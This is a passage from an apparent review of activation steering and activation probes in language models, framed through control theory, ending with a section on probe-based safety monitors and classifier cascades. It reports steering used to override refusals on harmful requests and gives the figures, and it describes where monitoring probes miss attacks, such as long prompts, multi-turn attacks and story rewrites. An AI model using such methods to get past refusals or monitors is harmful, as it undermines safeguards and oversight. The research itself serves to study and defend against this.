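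Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering against hallucination slightly increased it, although the same vectors had generally worked on two-choice questions. These scores are less certain than the accuracy figures because Raj used few prompts and did not compare the judge's scores with human ratings.

Some answers were also still running after 4,096 tokens. Raj grouped the answers to each prompt in threes, with one steered down, one unsteered and one steered up. In 12 of the 288 groups, all from Llama 3.1 8B, at least one answer ran this long. Raj removed these groups before the judge scored the rest, so the average scores leave out some of the worst failures. A two-choice test could not have detected these failures, because the model never has to finish an answer.

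### What else moves

*SteeringSafety (2025)*, a benchmark that covers nine aspects of safety, calls it "entanglement" when steering one safety behaviour changes others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such effects. It examines 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, ranging from thoroughness and use of analogies to refusal and detection of harmful intent.

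Ong and colleagues first checked whether each vector changed the behaviour it was meant to change, and kept the 47 to 52 per model that did. With each of these vectors, the model answered 96 prompts at five strengths, four times each. They used only strengths at which the text stayed coherent, so the results do not simply reflect the breakdown caused by over-steering. A separate 31-billion-parameter model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

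For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores as the strength increased. The average slope over all prompts, $M_{ij}$, says how much steering behaviour $i$ changes behaviour $j$. Multiplying it by $w_i$, the width of the range of strengths they tested, gives the total change:

$$\Delta_{ij} = w_i M_{ij}.$$

If a score rises by 5 points per unit of steering strength and the range is 0.1 units wide, the side effect is 0.5 points. These numbers form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

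Side effects were statistically significant for 33% of pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 49% in Gemma-3-12B and 50% in Qwen2.5-7B. A typical vector therefore changed between 22 and 33 other behaviours. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest were around one point. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards clearer explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007, even at much higher strengths.

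One pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. It runs from terse answers to elaborate ones, with more initiative, deeper explanations and more step-by-step help. A vector meant to change something else often moves the model along this line too. Answer length alone explains at most 19% of the side effects, so the pattern isn't just longer answers scoring higher. The pattern is much weaker in unsteered text, where the main pattern explains only 9% to 10% of the variance.

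Ong and colleagues estimate that the matrix has only 4.6 to 4.9 effective dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 after they shuffled its entries. (This estimate must weight or centre the data differently from the 64% figure, because a count based on shares of variance can't exceed 2.4 if one pattern holds 64%.) A developer could probably detect much of the unintended change by tracking a few summary scores. But about half of the significant side effects changed little when the researchers removed the main pattern. Safety behaviours also fitted into the structure differently in the Gemma and Qwen models, so summary scores that work for one family might miss a safety problem in another.

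These side effects resemble control spillover, in which an actuator also shakes modes left out of the controller's design. The engineers who studied the aluminium beam had an equation that bounds the total effect, but Ong and colleagues do not. Their matrix gives average effects on 67 behaviours across 96 prompts, so it would not show a harmful effect on any other behaviour. Open-loop steering has no sensor through which side effects could feed back and cause instability, so neither these results nor Raj's show how close a steered model is to becoming unstable.

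### Why comparing vectors does not predict side effects

We might expect two vectors that point in similar directions to have similar effects. The usual measure of how closely their directions match is cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It is symmetric, so comparing A with B gives the same number as comparing B with A.

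The effects are often not symmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Ong and colleagues found that the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs where each behaviour significantly affected the other. A symmetric measure makes the same prediction for both effects, so it must get one wrong in each of these pairs.

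This asymmetry is possible because the direction that produces a behaviour can differ from the direction that reveals it. Suppose activations have only two numbers:

| Behaviour | Steering vector | Probe weights |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5) |
| Disclosing uncertainty | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) |

The thoroughness and disclosure vectors each raise the reading for their own behaviour by 1. The thoroughness vector also raises the disclosure reading by 0.5, while the disclosure vector lowers the thoroughness reading by 0.5. Neither effect is apparent from the cosine similarity between the two vectors, which is zero.

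Asymmetry only partly explains why the comparison fails. If opposite signs were the only difficulty, a symmetric measure could still predict the sign of 87% to 91% of the effects in these pairs. But ordinary cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. Developers sometimes check that a new vector won't weaken refusals by confirming that it has little similarity to the model's refusal direction. Ong and colleagues found that this similarity did not predict the effect on refusal, so passing the check is no evidence that the vector is safe.

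Their own method also accounts for the layers between the push and the reading. They trained a linear probe $r_j$ for each behaviour on ordinary, unsteered answers, then fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts activations four to five layers after the point where the vector enters. The forecast is

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j,$$

where $v_i$ is the steering vector. The matrix carries the push forward, and the probe estimates how it would affect the second behaviour. The method needs fewer than 2,100 unsteered answers per model, compared with about 128,000 steered ones for the full cross-effect matrix.

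For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. This covers only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could recognise well. The method was worse at predicting size. A behaviour's average sensitivity to other vectors was a better guide to which side effects would be largest, but measuring it requires the steering experiments that forecasting is meant to avoid.

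Replacing the matrix $W$ with the activation changes from real steering improved the forecasts only modestly, so most of the remaining error comes from the probes. These are trained to recognise behaviours in ordinary text and may be less accurate on steered text. The scores being predicted are also in some doubt. Two judge models agreed closely, but a human rater's ranking of the answers matched the main judge's well for only 4 of the 15 behaviours checked.

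A forecast that gets the direction wrong in about a quarter of cases can help a developer decide which side effects to test first, but it can't replace the tests.

### Which behaviours can be steered?

Some behaviours barely respond to a steering vector at any strength. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, looked at how much depends on the detail of the request. Their broadest targets name an attitude, such as enthusiasm. Others specify how to express it, such as with celebratory emphasis, and the narrowest require an exact word, such as "hooray". The score runs from 0 to 4 and is high only if the answer shows the target, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently. These are the results for sentiment in Gemma-2-9B:

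| Method | Attitude | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.61 | 1.40 | 0.00 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 2.92 | 2.68 | 0.08 |
| Trained vector | 3.21 | 2.53 | 1.64 |
| Prompt without examples | 3.18 | 3.39 | 2.99 |

A steering vector can work as well as a prompt when the target is a general attitude, but one computed as a simple difference of means doesn't work when the target is exact wording. Two other models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed similar declines. Fan and colleagues found the same tendency in their smaller models, where steering succeeded 7% to 15% of the time for formatting and other surface features, and 13% to 30% of the time for more abstract targets.

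Timing may be part of the reason. An enthusiastic tone suits nearly every token of an answer, so a constant push helps throughout. The word "hooray" has to appear only once, in a suitable place, but a fixed vector makes it more likely everywhere.

Steering may also work less well when a behaviour depends on factual knowledge. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B and scored the answers from 0 to 100. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting 87.9. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. They suggest that a vector can change how a model speaks but cannot supply the facts it needs to imitate a particular person. Their results are not entirely consistent, because the ranking of behaviours depends on how a developer chooses the steering strength. When they varied the strength,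 formatting cues and stock characters such as pirates peaked highest, and personality traits peaked lower.

Some of the largest gains over prompting came from vectors for unwanted traits: hallucination, sycophancy and power-seeking. Someone with access to a model's activations could therefore make it behave worse without retraining it.

### Can the training examples predict success?

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examines whether the examples used to make a vector can help predict how reliably it will steer, before a developer runs thousands of tests. In Llama 2 7B Chat, across 36 sets of questions, steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when wanted and unwanted activations overlapped little along the vector. Changing the style of the example prompts produced vectors that pointed in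 different directions but worked about equally well, so rewording the examples is unlikely to fix a behaviour that steers badly.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested this idea on six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}.$$

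The numerator is the squared distance between the average wanted and unwanted activations, and the denominator is the sum of the variances within each group. If the averages are 2 units apart and each group has a total variance of 1, the ratio is 2. With a variance of 8 in each group, the ratio falls to 0.25 and the groups overlap much more.

The correlation between this ratio and steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82 in the six models. Bhattarai and Alhanai defined steerability as how quickly the model's preference for the wanted answer rises with the steering strength. Some of the correlation could be automatic, since a longer vector raises the ratio and also pushes harder at the same nominal strength. But a measure of how well the example pairs agree in direction, which ignores length, correlated with steerability almost as strongly (0.63 to 0.82).

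They also built artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the behaviour. In these, a high ratio usually meant the steering vector lay close to that direction. This fits the idea that steering works when the examples isolate the behaviour from everything else that varies between them, although the evidence from real models is only correlational.

Bas and Novak reached the opposite conclusion. Across their 50 behaviours, the correlation between separation and steering success was effectively zero (−0.045). The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the studies used different methods. Bas and Novak measured the gap between the groups without dividing it by the spread within them, and judged success by open-ended answers. Bhattarai and Alhanai used only multiple-choice questions, and Raj's results for hallucination show that success on these may not carry over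 to free text. A high ratio of gap to spread is therefore a reason to try a vector, but a developer still has to read what the steered model writes.

### Would a prompt do better?

The simplest alternative to steering is often to tell the model what to do. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It measured how clearly the answers expressed a target concept, and combined eleven side effects on fluency, ability and safety into one score. No method that altered activations made the concept clearer than a well-written prompt did without also causing more side effects. For most methods with adjustable strength, the side effects grew as the concept became clearer. The score weights all eleven side effects equally, so a developer who cares mainly about one could rank the methods differently.

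Simple vectors were also much weaker than prompts. On a scale from 0 to 2, a difference-of-means vector raised the expression of the concept in the 2-billion-parameter model by 0.31, while a prompt raised it by 0.96. A more elaborate method that learns how strongly to steer at each token achieved 1.31, but it made the answers less relevant to the user's instruction.

Prompts also held up better when the user's language changed. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With the difference-of-means vector, the model expressed the concept about as well as in English, but the loss of fluency more than doubled, from 0.26 to 0.58 points on a two-point scale. A developer who checked only for the intended behaviour would have missed this additional loss.

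Bas and Novak found a similar drop in answer quality in Llama 3.1 8B. On their scale of 0 to 100, steered answers averaged 44 for relevance to the question and 49 for coherence. Prompted answers from the same model and from GPT-4.1 averaged about 80 for relevance and 88 for coherence.

A vector has the advantage of adjustable strength, and weak steering is not always harmful. Yang and colleagues found that some weak interventions improved scores on unrelated tests. Reversing the vector removed the improvement or turned it into a decline, so the gain came from the vector's direction and not from just any small disturbance.

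## Does feedback make steering more reliable?

Feedback lets a controller adjust how strongly it steers based on the activation it measures, which a steering vector of fixed strength cannot do. Researchers have tested feedback both across the layers of a model and across the tokens of an answer.

### Proportional, integral and derivative action

A PID controller adds together three corrections. The proportional term is the current error times a constant. On its own, it left the cruise controller slightly below its target. The integral term, a running sum of past errors, removed that gap.

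The running sum can also cause overshoot. While a car is accelerating towards 65 mph, every reading is too low, so the sum builds up. The sum remains when the car reaches 65, so the car keeps accelerating until enough readings above 65 have reduced it. The derivative term reduces this overshoot by responding to changes in the error. If the car was 5 mph too slow at the last reading and is 3 mph too slow now, the error is shrinking, so the term reduces the throttle before the car reaches 65. But it also reacts to noise in the readings.

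### Corrections computed in advance

Nguyen and colleagues show that several common steering methods act as proportional controllers whose time steps are the model's layers. The error $e_k$ is the average wanted activation at layer $k$ minus the average unwanted one, and steering adds a push $u_k$ proportional to it. Approximately,

$$e_{k+1} = A_k\,(e_k - u_k) + w_k,$$

where $A_k$ is the layer's average Jacobian and $w_k$ is the new error that arises because individual examples respond differently from the average.

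Suppose the error is a single number, $A_k$ is 1, and each layer adds a disturbance of 0.1. If the push is half the error, the error settles at 0.2, where each layer removes 0.1 and adds 0.1. With an integral term, the running sum settles at 0.1, cancelling the disturbance, and the error goes to zero. In a real model, the sum can cancel only the part of the disturbance that a push can reach through the next layer.

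A steady error is the error that remains after many steps, but most language models have only a few dozen layers. Nguyen and colleagues plotted how much of the initial error remained in a randomly initialised model with 150 layers and in Qwen2.5-3B, a trained model with 3 billion parameters. Under proportional control, the error levelled off above zero. Adding the integral term brought it close to zero after a large overshoot, and adding the derivative term reduced the overshoot.

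The two extra terms had a less clear effect on the text. In a test with 1,000 prompts that often lead to toxic text, a classifier flagged 4.17% of the unsteered continuations from Gemma-2-2B. Proportional steering lowered this to 0.68%, and adding the other two terms lowered it to 0.51%. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 5.80%, 1.21% and 0.72%. Results varied by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points between runs, so the further reductions from the extra terms could be due to chance.

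Nguyen and colleagues also used steering to override refusals in models of 3 to 27 billion parameters. Models steered with PID vectors answered a larger share of harmful requests than models steered with difference-of-means vectors. The difference was about 2 percentage points in four of the five models in their main comparison, and 5.8 points in Gemma-2-27B. The test set has 104 requests, so 2 points is about two requests.

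Skifstad and colleagues object that this design is effectively open loop because it adds the same precomputed vectors to every prompt. In their own tests, they found no clear benefit from the extra terms. On Gemma-2-2B, 0.86% of continuations were toxic with PID steering and 0.50% with the proportional method. On Qwen-2.5-14B, 3.52% were toxic with PID steering and 3.26% without steering.

### Correcting the activation actually observed

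The controller that Skifstad and colleagues propose measures each activation while the model is answering. At layer $k$, it takes the dot product of the last token's activation $z_k$ with a direction $v_k$, compares the result with a target $\beta_k^*$, and adds

$$u_k = (\beta_k^* - v_k \cdot z_k)\,K_k v_k.$$

If the target is 4, a prompt with a reading of 1 gets a push six times as strong as one with a reading of 3.5. With a target of zero and no matrix $K_k$, the formula becomes directional ablation, an existing method that removes the part of an activation that lies along $v_k$. Some simple steering methods therefore already contain a little feedback.

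The matrix $K_k$ accounts for what later layers will do to the push. Skifstad and colleagues compute it with the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared pushes over all the layers. The method works backwards from the last layer, treating each layer as approximately linear. The matrix is computed once, before anyone uses the model, but the size of the push still depends on the current activation.

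In full, the limit that Skifstad and colleagues prove on a steered activation's deviation $\delta z_k$ from its planned path is

$$\|\delta z_k\| \le \|\Phi_{k,1}\|\,\|\delta z_1\| + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \|\Phi_{k,i+1}\| \left(\|\varepsilon_i\| + \tfrac12 L_i \|\delta z_i\|^2\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is how far the planned path departs from what the layer would actually do, and $L_i$ measures the layer's curvature. The matrix $\Phi_{k,j}$ is the product of the controlled layers $A_i - K_i$ from layer $j$ to layer $k-1$, and describes how an early error grows or shrinks through those layers. If each controlled layer halves the deviation and adds at most 0.1, the deviation eventually stays below about 0.2. If each layer instead enlarges the deviation by 10% and still adds up to 0.1, it can reach about 16 after 30 layers, even if it starts at zero.

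The proof assumes each layer is a smooth function and the quadratic error term holds near the planned path. It also assumes the controller corrects the whole deviation, whereas the steering formula corrects only the part along $v_k$. The same argument works for the steering formula if $K_k v_k v_k^{\mathsf T}$ replaces $K_k$, but then nothing directly corrects deviations in other directions. A related limit on the reading itself assumes the planned path already has the target reading. Skifstad and colleagues linearise the model around the average wanted activations, which need not have that reading.

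In tests, the controller reduced toxicity more than the alternatives. Skifstad and colleagues also built an online PID controller that uses the same targets but no model of the layers. These are the percentages of toxic continuations:

| Model | Unsteered | PID computed in advance | Online PID | Linear-quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
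| Gemma-2-9B | 4.26 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 3.52 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.72 | – | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64 | – | 2.32 | 1.12 |

The two PID columns give the closest comparison between open-loop and closed-loop steering, though the online version also uses different targets. Feedback made almost no difference in two models and a large difference in the other two. In two smaller models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-3B, online PID raised perplexity from about 9 to 192 and 376, respectively, which suggests the text had become incoherent.

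The linear-quadratic controller usually did less damage. In Qwen-2.5-14B, simple activation addition reduced toxicity almost as much as the controller did, to 0.16%, but it lowered accuracy on an academic knowledge test from 79% to 61%, while the controller left accuracy at 79%. The controller still raised perplexity by about a third in Gemma-2-2B, and from 9 to 22 in Qwen-2.5-3B.

The linear-quadratic controller's advantage over online PID is harder to judge, because the same strength setting produces different amounts of steering in the two controllers. In a separate test on highly toxic prompts, Llama-3-8B produced 2.7% toxic text under online PID at a setting of 1. The linear-quadratic controller needed settings between 2 and 2.5 for a similar result. At those settings, the share of distinct word pairs, a rough measure of repetition, was also similar, at 54% for online PID and 55% to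 58% for the linear-quadratic controller. Text produced under online PID becomes incoherent at a setting of 2, but online PID steers much harder at that setting than the linear-quadratic controller does.

Skifstad and colleagues also tried to make answers more truthful, using questions based on common misconceptions. They multiplied the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so a model could not score well by giving noncommittal answers. The linear-quadratic controller raised this score from 53 to 76 in Qwen2.5-14B and from 55 to 85 in Qwen2.5-32B. The best competing methods reached 72 and 79. But accuracy on the knowledge test fell by about 7 points in both models, more than Raj's loosest limit on lost capability allows.

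### Deciding when to push

Eshraghi and colleagues keep the strength fixed and use feedback to choose which tokens to steer. With $e_t$ for the gap between the target and the reading at token $t$, the probability of steering that token is

$$p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar e_t, \qquad \bar e_t = (1-\beta)\,\bar e_{t-1} + \beta e_t,$$

cut off at 0 and 1. The average $\bar e_t$ gradually forgets old errors. A $\beta$ of 0.2 gives it a memory of about five tokens.

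To analyse the loop, they assume that the reading $s$ responds linearly:

$$s_{t+1} = \phi s_t + (1-\phi)s_0 + g m_t + \text{noise}.$$

The persistence $\phi$ is the share of the reading that carries over to the next token, $s_0$ is the unsteered level, and $g$ is the effect of one push. The variable $m_t$ is 1 if the controller steers the token and 0 otherwise. For a target $s^*$, the average error settles at

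$$e = \frac{(1-\phi)(s^* - s_0) - g p_0}{1 - \phi + g(\kappa_p + \kappa_i)}.$$

Suppose the persistence is 0.8, the steering gain 0.5, the target 1, the unsteered level 0 and the base probability 0.2. The numerator is $0.2 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$, and the results are:

| Controller | Calculation | Steady error | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.50 | 20% |
| Proportional gain of 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.33 | 27% |
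| The same, plus an integral gain of 0.4 | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.20 | 32% |

The integral term doesn't remove the error completely because it is a fading average of past errors, not a running sum. When the error is constant, the average equals the error, so the term only adds proportional gain.

In this example, steering 40% of tokens without feedback would hit the target exactly. Feedback helps when the prompt changes. If a new prompt lowers the unsteered level to −0.5, the fixed 40% rate misses the target by 0.5. A controller with the same base rate and both feedback terms steers 52% of tokens and misses by 0.2.

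Feedback can also make the reading swing back and forth. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that the linear loop is stable if

$$0 \le a < 1 \quad\text{and}\quad 0 \le g\kappa_i < \frac{(2-\beta)(1+a)}{\beta}, \qquad a = \phi - g\kappa_p.$$

With the example's numbers and a $\beta$ of 0.2, $a$ is 0.7 and $g\kappa_i$ is 0.2, which is far below the limit of 15.3. A developer would have to estimate $\phi$ and $g$ to check the condition on a language model.

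The proof applies only while the probability stays strictly between 0 and 1. In the experiments, the proportional gain was 1 and the readings were in standard deviations, so a drop of one standard deviation raised the probability by 1, its full range. Unless steering makes the readings much steadier, the probability is likely at 0 or 1 for more than half of the tokens. These limits do keep the readings from growing without bound, at least in the linear model. Even if the controller steered every token in the example, the average reading could not exceed 2.5.

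The experiments steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B toward less toxicity, more fear or more sadness. The clearest evidence comes from a test in Gemma 2 2B where every controller used the same vector at the same strength on about half of the tokens. Choosing tokens at random lowered the toxicity score by 0.12, while proportional feedback lowered it by 0.21 and both feedback terms lowered it by 0.24. Perplexity was 9.8 with random choice and 8.6 with both terms, compared with 8.4 for the unsteered model.

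The linear model doesn't explain this improvement. In that model every push has the same effect, so the average reading depends only on how many tokens the controller steers, not which ones. The improvement must come from differences between tokens, as Eshraghi and colleagues conclude. They add that their steady-error formula doesn't predict which controller will do best in these experiments, because they adjusted $p_0$ for each controller to keep the number of steered tokens equal.

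Steering fewer tokens also preserved more of the model's usefulness. When Gemma 2 2B followed ordinary instructions with the toxicity vector applied at every token, one judge model chose its answers over unsteered ones 43% of the time. With feedback and half of the tokens steered, the judge chose them 56% of the time. A simpler rule that steered the tokens with the lowest readings, with no memory of earlier ones, scored 57%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from reading the current activation, and memory helps mainly when the controller can steer only a few tokens.

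### When a fixed vector does better

Feedback has also had mixed results in robot control. Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, steer models that predict future camera images together with a robot's movements. They tried to restore performance after moving the camera, changing the gripper's starting position or adding noise to the images. For Cosmos-Policy, a 2-billion-parameter model, the success rates over 150 simulated trials per condition were:

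| Change | Unsteered | Fixed vector | Linear-quadratic feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera moved | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Gripper moved | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Noisy images | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |

Feedback did better than the fixed vector in two conditions and worse in the third. Each difference is less than twice its standard error, so these results are only weak evidence for either method. Hong and colleagues suggest that the fixed vector did well on noisy images because noisy and clean images produce clearly separated activations.

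The fixed vector's success depended on setting its strength precisely. On noisy images, it succeeded 67% of the time at a strength of 0.1, 33% at 0.15 and never at 0.2. A developer who tuned the strength on one kind of noise could easily over-steer on another.

In a second model, LingBot-VA, normal and disturbed activations did not separate well, and neither the fixed vector nor feedback helped much. With noisy images, the fixed vector reduced success from 59% to 38%, while feedback reduced it only to 56%. Feedback can limit the damage from a poorly chosen vector but can't make it useful.

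### Errors in the reading

A feedback controller holds its reading at the target, which helps only if the reading tracks the behaviour. Suppose the target is 1 and an unusual prompt raises the reading by 0.6 without changing the behaviour. A perfect controller stops when the reading reaches 1, which leaves the behaviour at 0.4. A fixed vector would avoid this error because it pushes equally hard whatever the reading is. Feedback therefore protects against changes in how the model responds, but it adds errors from the sensor.

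Skifstad and colleagues tried to override refusals in Gemma-2-9B, and their results show how a narrow signal can mislead. Without steering, the model refused all 104 harmful requests. With the linear-quadratic controller, its answers contained no typical refusal phrases, but a classifier judged that it had carried out only 14% of the requests. In the remaining answers, it neither refused nor did what the user asked. Correcting every token position instead of only the last raised the figure to 77%. Refusal phrases were absent in both versions, so a developer who counted only refusals would have seen no difference between them.

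Where a controller takes its reading also matters. In the linear-quadratic design, each layer's reading includes whatever the controller added at earlier layers, so the reading can approach its target before the model has responded in any other way. Eshraghi and colleagues' controller avoids this problem by reading and steering at a single layer, and by taking each reading before it steers. Its steering doesn't alter activations in earlier layers, so it can affect later readings only by changing which tokens the model writes. This makes the reading a better measure of whether steering has changed the text, provided the chosen direction still detects toxicity on the prompts users actually send.

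## What can a small probe detect inside a large model?

A feedback controller needs a sensor that still works on unfamiliar prompts, and so does a monitor that only blocks requests or raises an alarm. Google and Anthropic already use small probes to monitor the activations of their commercial models, and researchers have tested probes on open-weight models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

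### Why a few thousand numbers can be enough

A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, so it cannot make some very simple distinctions. Suppose an assistant reads whether a door is open or closed, then tells the user that it is open or that it is closed. The statement is false exactly when it differs from what the assistant read. If 1 means open and 0 means closed, a probe that takes these two numbers as input, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and an offset $b$, can detect false statements only by giving positive scores to (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not to (0, 0) or (1, 1). No weights can do this, because the scores in each pair add up to the same total, $w_1 + w_2 + 2b$. But if an earlier layer of the language model has already compared the two numbers and added the result to the residual stream, the probe needs only one weight.

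Probes need little computation because the large model does the difficult part and the probe reads the result. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) considers a linear probe that reads all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 numbers per activation. The probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. In an earlier experiment by Anthropic, a monitor that reused the main model's internals and added one layer's worth of computation slightly outperformed a standalone classifier whose overhead was about 25%.

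If probes read conclusions that the large model has already worked out, they should improve as models become more capable. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes to detect false statements in nine open-weight models. Every probe did much worse on the smallest model of each family, and almost all of them improved with the model's size. But a probe can't read a conclusion that the model never reached, so a lie detector should not flag a false statement that the model sincerely believes.

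### When prompts get longer

Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack probes on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Requests for help with an attack look a lot like legitimate security work. One harmless example asks how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax data breach. Users may also paste in entire code repositories, so a prompt can run to a million tokens. Training a probe on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so they trained most of their probes only on short prompts. They then tested the probes on long prompts in which an attack request came before, after or among the repositories.

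| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens only | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Best 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

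The linear probe fails because averaging the token scores dilutes the attack. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and ordinary tokens score −1. With 900 ordinary tokens in the prompt, the average is −0.4. With 900,000, it is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt.

An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but this helps less in longer prompts. If each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the harmful tokens have 99% of the total weight in the shorter prompt, and the score is about 4.9. In the longer prompt, they have only 10% of the weight, and the score falls to −0.4.

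Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids dilution but creates the opposite problem, since among a million ordinary tokens a few will probably score high by chance. One version raised false alarms on 82% of ordinary long prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests compromises by taking a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and then keeping the highest:

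$$\text{score} = \max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $a_j$ is its weight. A window of ten harmful tokens scores 5 however long the rest of the prompt is, and a single odd token usually can't trigger an alarm by itself. The actual probe passes each activation through a small neural network first and uses ten sets of weights, so it is somewhat larger than a linear probe. It still costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking Gemini.

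Changes other than length also caused trouble. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 14% and 21%, respectively. But on a set of well-known jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4% and Gemini missed 8.7%. The two monitors fail on different prompts, so combining them is useful.

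### Rare harms need a second stage

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe detects 95% of harmful requests and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. The chance that a flagged request is really harmful is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.001 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.087.$$

In a million requests, the probe catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its flags are correct. A company that refused every flagged request would refuse more than ten harmless requests for each harmful one. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%.

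A second monitor can fix this, and it can use more compute per request because it examines only the 1,095 requests out of a million that the first one flagged. If it also detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, it flags 90 harmful and 10 harmless requests, so 90% of the final flags are correct. This assumes that the two monitors make independent errors. If the second monitor instead flags 20% of the harmless requests that the first wrongly flagged, 200 false alarms remain and only 31% of the final flags are correct.

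Kramár and colleagues used their probe to classify the clear cases and sent those with intermediate scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combined system had a lower error rate than either monitor alone when it sent about 8% of cases to Gemini. At another setting, it did better than Gemini alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. These comparisons are uncertain because most of the confidence intervals overlap. Sending still more cases to Gemini made the results worse, because Gemini then replaced correct classifications from the probe with wrong ones.

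Anthropic uses a similar cascade to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can afford more false alarms if a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. The first stage is a linear probe that reads every layer while the model writes its answer. If the score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the whole exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

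$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The probe has to judge an unfinished answer, but its training labels describe complete exchanges. Two answers may begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one becomes dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by averaging the scores over 16 tokens and weighting each position's training error by

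$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{z_{t'}/\tau}},$$

where $z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ is a constant, which they set to 1. A position with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3, so the probe can score the harmless opening as harmless at almost no cost. Removing either the averaging or the weighting let more attacks through, and so did reading fewer layers.

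Cunningham and colleagues also checked whether the two stages, the probe and the Haiku classifier, make similar errors. On attempted jailbreaks, the two stages' scores agreed less with each other than the scores of two external classifiers did. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than the more expensive combination of the two external classifiers.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused only about one request in 2,000 (0.05%). If one request in 10,000 had been harmful, at least four out of five of these refusals would have been mistakes. Anthropic estimates that the system requires roughly 1% more computation.

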